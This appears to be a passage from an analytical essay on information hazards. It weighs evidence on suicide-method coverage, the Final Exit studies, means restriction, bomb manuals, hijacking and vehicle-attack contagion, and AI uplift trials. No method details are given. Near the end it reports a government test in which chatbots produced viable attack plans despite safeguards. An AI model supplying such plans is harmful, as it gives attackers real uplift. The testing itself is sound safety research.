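The meta-analysis also leaves out the cases in which information probably matters most. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded 19 reports on emerging methods, meaning methods that accounted for less than 5 percent of suicides before the coverage. A news story may be the first that many readers hear of a new method, which makes the story an idea hazard and, if it gives details, a data hazard too. The 30 percent figure mostly concerns methods that people already knew about, so it could understate how much news of an unfamiliar method changes what people do.

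### Two explanations for the same rise

A person who identifies with a celebrity who died by suicide may copy the whole act, including the method. Another person may have been considering suicide for months and have no interest in the celebrity, but choose the method because the news brought it to mind. Both deaths would add to a rise in suicides by that method, and one would expect such a rise whether the only cause was identification or information about the method.

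Gunnell and Biddle emphasize the second explanation. They warn that reporting a method risks making it "cognitively available", meaning it comes to mind more readily when someone is choosing a method. They cite research in which survivors of serious attempts said media reports had influenced their choice. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also use this idea to explain the 30 percent rise, along with identification and the possibility that coverage makes suicide seem normal, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

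Cognitive availability differs from instruction, though the two are easy to confuse. A headline can remind someone of a method they have known about for years without explaining how to use it. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard. Even if availability caused the entire 30 percent rise, the studies would not show that step-by-step directions make suicides more frequent or more often fatal.

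The evidence for identification is also weaker than it first appears. Domaradzki distinguishes between identifying with people who resemble oneself and identifying with people one admires. If imitation depended on resemblance, Williams's death at 63 should have affected older men most. But the figures published by Fink and colleagues imply that suicides rose by about 11 percent among men and 10 percent among women, and by about 14 percent among people under 45 and 8 percent among older people. Australian research cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues fits the idea better, since deaths by Williams's method rose there especially among men aged 45 to 64.

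Admiration and cognitive availability could each explain why entertainers have a larger effect than other celebrities. Gunnell and Biddle observe that a celebrity's popularity affects both how attached people feel and how much the media report. With more coverage, more people hear about the method, and they hear about it more often.

The total number of suicides can rise because people switch to a more lethal method, as Gunnell and Biddle point out. Suppose 200 people attempt suicide and one attempt in ten is fatal, so that 20 people die. If 20 of the 200 switch to a method that is fatal half the time, 10 of them die, along with 18 of the other 180. The total rises from 20 to 28 with no additional attempts. This weakens a better argument that publicity affects more than the choice of method, in which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reason that the total would not have risen if people had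 only changed methods.

Deaths by other methods rose 3.1 percent after Williams's death, whereas they would have fallen if people had only switched methods. This makes it more likely that publicity increased the number of attempts, although an error in the forecast could account for a rise this small.

Media guidelines come closer to changing the information without changing the event, because they ask journalists not to describe the method. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies of whether journalists complied and found that the proportion of stories leaving out the method rose by a third after guidelines appeared. Only three studies measured suicides. Their pooled estimate was a 3 percent fall, with a confidence interval from a 16 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, so the effect on deaths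 remains unknown. Guidelines also discourage sensational language and prominent placement, so even a clear fall would not have shown that leaving out the method caused it.

A reader online can easily go from the news to a description of the method. Gunnell and Biddle report that visits to Wikipedia's page on one method rose sixfold on the day details of the television presenter Caroline Flack's death came out. If someone read the news, looked up the method and then died, a study of celebrity suicide would count the death as an effect of the publicity, even though the person had also read about the method elsewhere.

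## How to read the evidence on instructions

Researchers have studied instructions far less than publicity. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 163 studies of suicidal behaviour and the media. Only five were about books, and all five were about *Final Exit*. The Hemlock Society, an American group that advocated voluntary euthanasia, published the book in March 1991. In it, the journalist Derek Humphry described methods of suicide for people with terminal illnesses, but anyone could buy it.

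Three of the five studies describe individual patients. The other two, by Peter Marzuk and colleagues, compare deaths before and after publication and are the main evidence for the view that instructions change how people die but not how many people die.

### Deaths before and after *Final Exit*

Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) counted suicides in New York City in the year before and the year after the book came out. Deaths by the main method the book recommended more than quadrupled. Deaths by the other recommended method did not rise, and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

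Of the 144 people who died by either method in the year after the book's publication, 15 had a copy at the scene or left a note modelled on an example in it. Six of the 15 showed no evidence of serious physical illness. The true number of readers was probably higher, since some people may have borrowed the book or thrown it away.

Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon (1994) then compared 1990 with 1991 for the whole United States.

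| US suicides | 1990 | 1991 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recommended method | 334 | 437 | +103 (30.8%) |
| Other recommended method | 3,143 | 3,314 | +171 (5.4%) |
| Both together | 3,477 | 3,751 | +274 (7.9%) |

They found no change in the total number of suicides or in deaths by any other method. The usual interpretation is that people who would have killed themselves anyway switched to the methods in the book. Pirkis and colleagues conclude that the book's influence "may have been limited to choice of method". Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon are more cautious, writing that their data "support, but cannot conclusively prove" that the book influenced which method people chose.

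### What a flat total can show

Official statistics recorded 30,906 suicides in the United States in 1990, so the 274 extra deaths by the two methods are equal to about 0.9 percent of that total. The total would have stayed at 30,906 if all 274 people would otherwise have died by another method, and risen to 31,180 if all of them would otherwise have lived. Telling these two possibilities apart requires detecting a change of less than 1 percent.

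The national total often changes by more than that. *Suicide in the United States, 1980–1992* (Kachur, Potter and colleagues, 1995) reports 30,484 suicides in 1992, 422 fewer than in 1990. From 1980 to 1992, the annual number grew by an average of about 300 a year.

Chance also limits what the comparison can show. If suicides occurred independently of one another, a yearly count would typically vary by about its square root, here 176, and two such counts would typically differ by about 250. A change would have to reach nearly 500 to be significant on a standard test, so the book could have caused all 274 deaths without producing a significant rise in the total.

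The finding on other methods has the same weakness. If 274 people had switched methods, deaths by all other methods should have fallen by 274, yet Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon found no change there either. Taken literally, the results contradict each other, because the total cannot stay the same if deaths by two methods rise and deaths by the others don't fall. "No change" must therefore mean "no change large enough to detect", which doesn't favour substitution over additional deaths.

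The rise in the main method, from 334 to 437, is nearly four times the typical random difference between two counts of that size. The rise in the other method is only about twice the typical difference, so it could much more easily be due to chance, and New York had no such rise. The evidence that the book affected the other method is therefore weaker.

New York City's flat suicide total is no more informative than the national one. New York State had about 8 suicides per 100,000 people in 1990. At that rate, a city of 7.3 million would have had roughly 600 a year. Deaths by the main recommended method made up less than 5 percent of the city's suicides in the year after publication, or fewer than 30 on this estimate. Chance alone could easily change the city's total by that many from one year to the next.

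The national study also compares calendar years, but the book came out in March 1991 and did not top the New York Times bestseller list until August. Many of the deaths counted for 1991 therefore happened before most readers had heard of the book. This would make any effect look smaller, whether the book changed people's methods or caused additional deaths.

### Evidence that people followed the book

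A New Mexico study gives more direct evidence that readers followed the instructions. Magallanes and Kastenbaum (2016) reviewed deaths between 1985 and 2012 by the main recommended method and close variants of it. In the 88 cases with enough information to judge, 20 people had seen *Final Exit* or related material.

Humphry later added a variation to the method. In the researchers' model, people who used the variation were more likely to have had the book or related material by a factor of 53. A general rise in interest in suicide would not explain this match between the text and what its readers did. But the exact factor is unreliable because there were so few cases, and investigators who recognized the variation may have searched harder for the book.

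Only four of the 20 people had a terminal disease. Pirkis and colleagues report that Humphry objects to this kind of figure. He argues that terminally ill people who use the book often have a relative or friend with them who removes the evidence afterwards, so the coroner records the illness as the cause of death. People with depression, he says, usually die alone, so investigators find the book. If he is right, the studies overstate the share of users who were not terminally ill and also miss some deaths in which people followed the instructions.

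In New Mexico, suicides stayed at about 7.4 percent of investigated deaths, but this adds little support for substitution. The researchers could document only 20 exposed people over about two decades, and one death a year would not visibly change a statewide percentage.

Other research suggests that dedicated manuals are only a small part of the information people use. Pirkis and colleagues describe a study of 593 coroners' reports on suicides in the United Kingdom in 2005. Only nine reports mentioned the internet, mostly as a source of information about methods. That figure is old, and coroners may not have checked every computer. In another study, of 22 people who survived nearly fatal attempts, eight had used information from the internet, which they found on professional, general knowledge and news sites rather than on sites devoted to suicide.

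### A how-to book with a national audience

*Final Exit* described suicide methods, but it also argued for a right to die and spent 18 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues noted that other advocates of assisted suicide, including Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, were also receiving wide publicity at the time. A rise in deaths after March 1991 could therefore reflect the instructions, the argument that suicide can be reasonable, or news coverage that drew attention to the method.

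The studies of individual patients show how publicity can lead vulnerable people to seek out instructions. One woman had felt very low for only a few days when she heard about the book on television and went to some trouble to get a copy. She tried to follow its advice, survived, and later felt hopeful about her future. A man in a psychiatric facility also heard about the book on television and tried to order it through the library, but the librarian alerted the staff, who treated him.

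Two other patients followed the book's instructions and survived, although both had expected to die. One had bought it to learn a particular fact and the other "just in case". Both said they found it comforting. The comfort could have made them more willing to act, or they may have just felt relieved to have a plan, and two cases are too few to tell which. Their survival shows that following written instructions does not guarantee the promised result.

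These studies are hard to apply to a chatbot's answer. News coverage of the book may have caused part of the rise in the use of its recommended methods, in which case the studies overstate the effect of the instructions. But they could also understate the effect of a chatbot's answer, because readers had to hear about the book, find it and buy it, while a chatbot can describe a method within seconds of being asked.

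### How a change of method can raise deaths

Even pure substitution could have cost lives if the methods in the book were more often fatal than the ones people gave up. Suppose all 274 extra deaths were among people who would have attempted suicide anyway, by a different method. The number who would have survived depends on how the two methods compare. Let *f*<sub>old</sub> be the share of attempts that are fatal with the method they would have used, and *f*<sub>new</sub> the share with the method in the book. The number of additional deaths is then

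274 × (1 − *f*<sub>old</sub> / *f*<sub>new</sub>)

If the old method was half as lethal as the new one, the book added 137 deaths without more people making an attempt. If the two were equally lethal, it added none. If the old method was more lethal, the switch saved some lives.

Nobody knows what these people would have done otherwise, so the formula can't give a number. But it shows why "they would have tried anyway" is a weaker defence of a manual than it sounds.

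### What happens when a lethal method becomes harder to use

Governments have run something like the reverse of the *Final Exit* experiment by banning lethal products or making them safer, which takes away a method instead of describing one. Researchers call this means restriction. It would not reduce total suicides if people always found an equally lethal alternative.

Total suicides fell in several countries after a lethal means became less dangerous or was banned. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access* reports that the United Kingdom's suicide rate fell by 30 percent after a hazard found in many homes became much less dangerous in the 1960s. In Sri Lanka, the suicide rate halved after a series of bans on highly toxic products. In Western Samoa, suicide deaths rose when one such product arrived and fell after it was banned, while the number of attempts did not follow the same pattern. This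 comes close to directly observing a change in the success rate *s* without a matching change in how many people act.

A later round of Sri Lankan bans, between 2008 and 2011, let researchers check whether people switched to other methods. According to *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, deaths by other methods rose, but by much less than deaths from the banned products fell. Total suicides fell by 21 percent from 2011 to 2015.

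*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 systematic reviews that covered 179 studies. Product bans like Sri Lanka's had some of the best support, with overall suicide rates falling 7 to 45 percent in the higher-quality studies. That range comes from a review by Rubbo and colleagues of nine studies in six Asian countries. Only five of the nine measured overall suicides, and four of those found a decline.

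Some restrictions led to more substitution. Steeg and colleagues describe a review of measures like the British one in 13 countries. Deaths by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. Even the British case is less clear than the 30 percent figure suggests, because *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* cites a reanalysis for England and Wales that found a rise in deaths by another method, mainly among women and younger men. Most of the studies are observational, and Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

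The common explanation for why restriction works is that suicidal crises are often brief. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* sets out the argument that a person who cannot reach a preferred method may delay until the crisis passes, and that someone who switches to a less lethal method is more likely to survive. This counts against the assumption that anyone who used the methods in *Final Exit* would have died that year anyway.

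Bans are still indirect evidence about instructions. A ban takes away a product that people already know how to use, while a manual tells them about another option without removing the old ones. A ban also works fastest on impulsive attempts, whereas a person who buys and reads a book has usually spent some time planning. Bans show that the lethality of the available methods affects how many people die, but not how often a lack of information keeps someone alive.

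The spread of new methods is a closer comparison, because people have to learn of a method before they can use it. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of three periods in which a new method became common in England and Wales or Taiwan, found that overall suicide rates generally rose too. The size of the rise varied between periods and between men and women. To estimate how many deaths the new methods added, the researchers assumed that 30 percent of the deaths by those methods would not otherwise have happened, a figure they took from the fall in British suicides described above.

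Under the same assumption, about 82 of the 274 extra deaths in 1991 would be additional suicides. That would be a serious harm, but it would raise the US total by less than 0.3 percent, far too little to detect by comparing two years. The true figure for *Final Exit* could be higher or lower than the assumed 30 percent.

Even when a new method spreads quickly, information about it is not always the cause. Pirkis and colleagues describe a South Korean study of a method whose use rose 14-fold between 2007 and 2011. Online news, posts and searches about the method rose along with the deaths. After an early burst of coverage, however, the online activity coincided with the deaths or followed them, so some of the discussion was probably a response to the deaths.

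### Written technique and practical skill

Manuals for violent attacks raise a different problem, because following the instructions may take skill that the reader does not have. *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) uses the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which can be written down. It uses *mētis* for practical knowledge, which comes from experience with particular situations and largely overlaps with tacit knowledge. A cookbook can give the ingredients and oven temperature for bread, but a beginner still has to learn how the dough should feel.

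Kenney disagreed with the many analysts at the time who thought the internet could replace training camps. He argued that it gave militants plenty of techne (technical knowledge that can be written down) but was not much use for passing on mētis (practical skill learned through experience). He suggested that this was one likely reason al-Qaeda and other Islamist groups had not made more use of online training.

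Ramsay (2016), in *‘Terrorist’ Use of the Internet*, cites Kenney and others for the claims that online bomb-making instructions are often unreliable and that readers find even good ones difficult to put into practice. A better author could fix the first problem, but the second would remain even if the text were perfect. Kenney's distinction explains only the second. Uplift trials of AI systems can test whether an assistant that answers follow-up questions overcomes either problem.

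Failed attempts can also injure the person who makes them. In 1996, police said that a teenager who had lost fingers while building a bomb had found the plans on the internet. The plans gave him enough information to start building the bomb but not the skill to build it safely.

Kenney's argument applies most strongly to acts that are hard to carry out. It is much less reassuring about simple acts, because they require little practice and a reader can do more with written steps alone. It also concerns what documents could teach around 2010, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit on what people can learn online.

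### How often attackers used manuals and how often they failed

In the 1990s the US government studied how available bomb-making instructions were and whether terrorists had used them. Congress ordered the study in 1996 instead of banning the teaching of bomb-making with criminal intent, which Senator Dianne Feinstein had repeatedly proposed. She recounted in the US Senate's debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) that the Senate had passed the ban twice and that negotiators with the House had removed it both times.

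The result was the US Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997). Its main findings, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, were that manuals were easy to find online and elsewhere, and that criminals had used the information and would continue to do so. Law enforcement officials expected the wider availability of instructions to play a significant role in future terrorist acts, according to a White House file from the Domestic Policy Council.

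The first finding is documented, but the prediction rests on investigators' judgement. Investigators see cases in which someone built or planned to build a bomb but rarely see people who read a manual and gave up, so they cannot easily say how often reading one leads to an attack. When they find a manual in a suspect's home, they also have to ask whether he learned the technique from it or from someone he knew.

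Later research did not fill this gap well. Ramsay wrote in 2016 that very little research had systematically compared cases in which attackers used the internet with cases in which they did not. He offered some rough comparisons. The Lord's Resistance Army, from Uganda, became one of the world's deadliest rebel groups, apparently without ever running a website. Palestinian militants hijacked several aircraft in a coordinated operation in 1970, long before they could have planned it online.

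These examples show that groups can be deadly without online instructions. They are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who has no experienced comrades and may have only a manual to learn from. Ramsay was also writing about every use of the internet, including propaganda and recruitment, so his comparisons do not isolate the effect of manuals.

Some attackers succeeded with the help of written instructions. The Justice Department found that criminals had used published bomb-making information, and the killer who prepared with *Hit Man* committed three murders. Shooting someone takes far less technical skill than building a complex weapon, so the *Hit Man* case fits Kenney's distinction, but it also shows that attackers who lack mētis can still do harm with some manuals.

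Measuring what a manual contributes requires comparing how often equally capable people succeed with and without it. A list of successes or a high failure rate is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult attack without a manual and 10 succeed. If 30 of another 1,000 equally capable people succeed with a manual, it has tripled the number of successful attacks, even though 97 percent of its users failed. If only 10 succeed with the manual, it has not increased the number of successful attacks, even though all 10 successful attackers used it.

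## How to tell which route caused a rise

When harmful acts become more common after a publication, the numbers alone do not show whether people copied an example or used instructions. Five observations help separate the two explanations. Any of them can mislead, so a conclusion is safer when several support it.

| Observation | If people imitated an example | If people used instructions |
|---|---|---|
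| Total acts and mix of methods | More attempts in total, often by the publicized method | More attempts by the described method and fewer by others |
| Timing | A quick rise that fades with the publicity | A rise that lasts while the text is available and the method works |
| Who acts | People who identify with the model | People who already wanted to act but did not know how |
| Success per attempt | No change, or a fall as less prepared people join in | A rise |
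| Details already public | A rise is still possible | Little or no rise, because readers learn nothing new |

Comparing the total with the mix of methods works best when researchers can count attempts, because good instructions can increase completed acts even if nobody new attempts one. A total can also look flat because the change is too small to detect, as with *Final Exit*. A shift between methods does not prove that anyone learned a technique, since publicity can remind people of a method they already knew.

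How long a rise lasts helps show which route caused it, because news coverage fades while a text stays available. But instructions can also have a brief effect if people read a manual mainly while it is in the news, or if authorities find a way to block the method it describes. Imitation can last longer than expected if each new act makes news and inspires another.

If the people who act resemble the person in the publicized act in age, sex or beliefs, identification with that person is a plausible cause. But a manual's readers may also resemble one another, because the same kind of person looks for it. Resemblance between the crimes is even weaker evidence, since crimes can be alike without one copying another. Surette scored 53 supposed copycat crimes linked to films and found adequate evidence of copying in slightly under 40 percent.

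A higher success rate is the most direct sign of instruction, but the overall rate can fall even when instructions help. Suppose 100 experienced people make an attempt and 30 succeed. A manual raises their success rate to 40 percent and also attracts 100 beginners, of whom 10 succeed. Successes rise from 30 to 50, but the overall success rate falls from 30 to 25 percent.

A text's instructions cannot have caused a rise if readers already knew everything in it. But information can be public without being widely known. Lewis and colleagues argue that publicizing an insight can be risky even if it is easy to rediscover, when many unsophisticated people might misuse it. A stricter test is whether an unusual detail, such as the variation in the New Mexico study of *Final Exit*, appears first in the text and then in later acts.

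### Hijackings after successes and failures

Hijackings surged in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Some hijackers wanted to be flown somewhere, most often Cuba, and others wanted money. Holden (1986), in *The contagiousness of aircraft highjacking*, modelled whether each attempt led to more and found that successful hijackings did but failed ones did not. A hijacking counted as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and were not immediately caught or killed.

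*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports his estimates. Each successful hijacking for transportation led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two. The median delays were 60 and 44 days, respectively. This contagion accounted for 53 percent of transportation attempts and 85 percent of extortion attempts. Hijackings of one type did not lead to attempts of the other type.

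These figures show how the success rate affects imitation. Let *k* be the number of attempts that each success inspires and *s* the share of attempts that succeed. An average attempt then leads to *k* × *s* more. For extortion, *k* is 2 and the product is about 0.85, which implies that roughly 42 percent of attempts succeeded. If the product stays below one, each attempt that starts independently leads to a chain that eventually dies out. Counting the first attempt, the average length of the chain is

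1 / (1 − *k* × *s*)

For extortion, that is nearly seven attempts. If only half as many attempts had succeeded, it would have been fewer than two. The calculation assumes constant rates, although hijacking was changing quickly during this period. Still, it shows that anything that helps attempts succeed, including good instructions, can also increase imitation if the successes become public.

Identification alone does not easily explain why only successes were contagious, because a failed hijacker also gives people someone to copy. A success also shows that the plan can work and that the hijacker may get away with it. In November 1971, a man using the name D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 and escaped, and a rash of extortion hijackings followed. In Bostrom's terms, such a success is an idea hazard as well as an example. Another possible explanation is that failures received less coverage.

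Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and hijackings to Cuba became less frequent afterwards. The law did not change how anyone could take over a plane, so the decline is some evidence that hijackers responded to the likely outcome.

Dugan and colleagues also examined what made hijackings succeed, which helps show whether hijackers were learning technique. In 827 attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985, an attempt was not significantly more likely to succeed if the previous one had succeeded. Successes therefore seem to have encouraged people to try without making them better at it, but greater vigilance after a success could have hidden some learning. Success is also an imperfect measure of skill, because its definition depends partly on what happens after landing. After Cuba's law, the estimated probability that a hijacking to Cuba would succeed fell from 86 to 50 percent, although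 the law had not made hijackers less skilled.

Dugan and colleagues ran their own test of contagion and found that new hijacking attempts came sooner after several successful ones close together. The pattern did not appear among the 123 terrorist hijackings, so Holden's result may not apply to people with a political cause. They acknowledge that some unmeasured cause could have made hijackings cluster.

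Why the wave ended is harder to determine. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 303 hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972. None of the 225 hijackers in the first two years died during a hijacking, but 21 of the 120 in 1972 did. US airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Screening made it harder for hijackers to succeed, and the deaths gave them a reason not to try, so the fall does not show which mattered more.

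Holden's result applies to instructions in one respect. A manual or chatbot could encourage an attempt by convincing a doubtful reader that a method works, much as a successful hijacking did. But hijackers were responding to real, widely reported successes, and a list of steps alone doesn't prove that a method works. The result also doesn't show how much instructions would improve a hijacker's chances.

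### Calls for vehicle attacks and the later wave

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State published calls for supporters to drive vehicles into crowds, and such attacks later became much more common. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) compared the dates of the calls with a database of 184 attacks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Earliest attack in the database |
| 2010 | A magazine published by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen calls for vehicle attacks |
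| 2014 | Islamic State makes its first calls |
| May 2015 | First clearly jihadist attack since the 2010 article |
| July 2016 | An attacker kills 86 people in Nice, France |
| November 2016 | An Islamic State magazine calls for vehicle attacks |
| May 2017 | Islamic State releases a video with a similar call |
| Next three months | Six jihadist attacks take place in France, the United Kingdom and Spain |

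The database contains 15 attacks from 2009 to 2013 and 125 from 2014 to September 2019, a rise from 3 a year to nearly 22. The first clearly jihadist attack came 55 months after the 2010 article, so the article is unlikely to have caused a quick rise. A cluster of attacks followed the November 2016 magazine article, but the attack in Nice came four months before that article and could have inspired both the article and the attackers.

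A long gap does not entirely rule out influence. Israeli officials who traced attackers' internet activity found that they had often thought of attacking well before they did. Repeated calls might also have a cumulative effect that would not show up around any single date.

*'I did my bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) gives another reason to doubt that the 2010 article caused the wave. Fewer than 1,000 British internet addresses downloaded the article. Later issues of the magazine had more than 54,000 downloads in the United Kingdom over about three months, but those issues contained nothing about vehicle attacks.

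The instructions also added little to what readers already knew, since the tactic was decades old and most adults can drive. The 2010 article recommended one unusual modification, but Jenkins and Butterworth found that none of the attackers used it, which is the opposite of the New Mexico finding.

Attacks also did not become deadlier on average, with about 3.5 deaths per attack from 2009 to 2013 and 2.6 from 2014 onwards. This is weak evidence against an effect of instructions, because minor attacks from earlier years are harder to find in news archives, which inflates the earlier average. Jihadist attacks were unusually deadly, with 144 deaths in 19 attacks, but 86 of those deaths were in the Nice attack.

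The attackers had little in common. Only 10 percent of the 184 attacks were jihadist, while people whom the sources described as mentally unstable carried out 49 percent. In June 2017 a man drove a van into Muslims outside a London mosque and said it was revenge for the London Bridge attack 16 days earlier, in which Islamic State supporters had also used a van. Miller and Hayward conclude that attackers were imitating the act more than any particular kind of person. If they are right, differences between attackers are not strong evidence against imitation.

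Substitution is a rival explanation. Better security may have made bombs and guns harder to obtain, so people who would have attacked anyway used vehicles. Miller and Hayward object that many security measures had been in place for decades before the wave. Jenkins and Butterworth find that objection weak, because intelligence work and controls on explosives had improved more recently. Their database contains only vehicle attacks, so it cannot show whether the total number of attacks rose or only the mix of methods changed.

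The timing of individual attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 2018, 26 of the 35 attacks fell into five clusters, each lasting less than a month. Jenkins and Butterworth take such clusters as evidence of contagion. But if 35 attacks were spread randomly over a year, some three-week periods would probably contain five of them. The rise after 2013 is much too large to be chance, but the rise alone does not show what caused it.

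The wave had subsided by 2019, but Jenkins and Butterworth recorded 27 attacks in the nine months to July 2025, the same monthly rate as in 2017. They still describe the pattern as clusters rather than a sustained trend. One reason may be that about 27 percent of perpetrators die, whereas hijackers in the late 1960s often went free.

This case supports contagion better than it supports an effect of the published instructions. It does not show that instructions are generally harmless. The weak response to these articles is almost no evidence about instructions for an act that requires rare knowledge, because instructions could help people far more with such an act.

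### A warning that drew attention to an option

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons program fits neither explanation well. Lewis and colleagues trace it to American warnings about bioterrorism, which they treat as an attention hazard. The warnings offered no attacker to imitate and, as far as this account goes, no technique to follow.

Al-Qaeda already wanted to attack the United States, so the warnings about biological weapons probably influenced what it tried to build more than whether it wanted to do harm. Counting attacks would miss this effect if the program never led to one. Checking whether the details were already public would also miss it, because people already knew about biological weapons.

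The evidence is thin. Lewis and colleagues devote half a sentence to the case and cite a single source. To show that the warnings caused the program, a researcher would need to know when the group's leaders first became interested in such weapons, which warnings they had seen, and whether they were already considering the weapons before they saw them. The group's own explanation of its choices would help, but it could be incomplete or self-serving.

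Even if the account is correct, starting a program is far from completing a weapon. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, which a public warning would not supply. They also note that information can substitute for other resources, so a group short of those resources may gain more from it.

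Studies of contagion can miss harm from instructions, because instructions can cause harm without a publicized act to imitate. A chatbot that names the most dangerous of several options could direct a user's attention to that option even if it refused to explain how to carry it out. The al-Qaeda case shows that this is possible in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

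### What inmates said about copying crime

Another way to separate the routes is to ask offenders what influenced them. In *Cause Or Catalyst*, Surette (2013) surveyed 574 inmates to test whether the media act more as a "trigger" for crime or a "rudder". He concluded that the media are mostly a rudder, shaping the crimes of people already inclined to offend.

Inmates at a jail in Orlando, Florida, completed an anonymous questionnaire. According to the University of Central Florida, they answered questions about whether they had ever looked for a fight after using media, wanted a gun after watching television or a film, or attempted a crime based on media content. They also answered questions about crime among their friends, relatives and neighbours. About 19 percent of the inmates considered the media a highly helpful source of information on how to commit crime.

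The Forensic Panel's *Violent Media a Rudder to the Motivated Criminal's Study* (2013) reports that 22 percent of inmates said they had committed a copycat crime. Seeing the media as a helpful source of crime information was the strongest predictor of copying, stronger than how much media an inmate consumed. Inmates whose friends and relatives had committed crimes were also more likely to report copying. These results suggest many of the inmates used the media to learn how to commit crimes, and few offended simply because they had seen a crime on screen.

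However, the choice of survey subjects favours that conclusion. Most of the inmates had more than five arrests, and only 8 percent were in jail on their first charge. Someone with a long record probably had other reasons to offend. If a film led a previously law-abiding person to commit one crime, the survey would probably miss that person, especially if the police never made an arrest.

Self-reports may also reveal instruction more easily than imitation. A burglar can remember learning a trick from a film, but he may not notice that years of admiring film criminals made burglary seem more acceptable. He may also blame a film to excuse himself, or deny its influence to take credit for the idea. Anonymity reduces the incentive to lie but does not help people understand their own motives.

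Another problem is that the survey relied on inmates' memories of their whole lives, and Surette notes in later work that many offenders date their copycat attempts to their teenage years. Someone who once copied a crime successfully might come to regard the media as helpful because of that experience. That view, the strongest predictor in the survey, would then be partly a result of copying rather than a cause.

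The numbers are small for serious crimes. Twenty-two percent of 574 is about 126 people. Only a fifth of the copycat crimes were violent, which is about 25 crimes if each person reported one. The Forensic Panel adds that the survey took place over four days in a single jail. The survey provides little evidence about people who plan rare attacks that require technical skill.

Even with these limits, the survey is a reason not to treat a lack of contagion as evidence that instructions are safe. If the media mainly steer people who would offend anyway, information could change how they commit crimes, and perhaps how often they succeed, without producing more offenders. But inmates' reports that the media helped them don't show that the information improved their results, since a burglar might have succeeded just as often with a method he learned from a friend.

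## How to measure what AI instructions add to a person's ability

Several teams have tested how much AI improves people's results using safe laboratory work and biology problems on a computer, since nobody can run the test with real weapons. AI helped novices a great deal with the computer problems, but much less, and possibly not at all, with the laboratory work.

### What a chatbot can add to a search engine

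People can already find a lot of dangerous information with a search engine. A chatbot could add detailed steps, a choice among options, or help when something goes wrong.

Detailed steps are a data hazard. If they are already online, a chatbot may only save the user the time needed to find and assemble them. Saving that time can still matter, because someone who would have given up after a week of reading may keep going if the answer takes an hour.

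Picking one approach from the many that a search returns is an idea or attention hazard. A novice often can't tell which approach suits their equipment and skill, and even perfect instructions are useless if the approach can't work.

A chatbot user who gets stuck can describe the problem or upload a photograph and ask what to change, which a manual's reader cannot do. Good answers would give the user some of the practical skill that Kenney thought documents could not convey.

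### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, two groups of people attempt the same task. The researchers choose a task that is safe but requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. They assign people to the groups at random and give everyone the same equipment and time. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. If *s*<sub>AI</sub> and *s*<sub>internet</sub> are the shares of each group that succeed, the uplift is

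*s*<sub>AI</sub> / *s*<sub>internet</sub>

The control group needs internet access because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. Suppose 2 percent of novices can complete a task with no help, 20 percent with the internet, and 22 percent with the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot seems to make novices 11 times as likely to succeed if the control group has no help, but it makes them only 1.1 times as likely to succeed as novices who have only the internet. If the chatbot refused to answer, the success rate would fall from 22 percent to 20 percent.

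A test without a control group can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not how much those answers add to a person's ability. In November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that GAO investigators had obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in less than 12 hours each. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, a second team would have needed to attempt the same task with only a search engine. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the test once on each chatbot, and the companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

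*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried over three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

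On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. This threefold difference is weak evidence of uplift, because if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without.

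The second attempts are also harder to interpret, because experts gave brief guidance to people who were stuck. The guidance probably narrowed the gap, since more people in the control group needed a second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the results as consistent with uplift but not as proof of it.

They also warn against choosing a task that most of the control group can complete, because AI then has little room to improve the result. A task can also be so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, and then even a large uplift may amount to a difference of one or two people.

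### Biology problems on a computer

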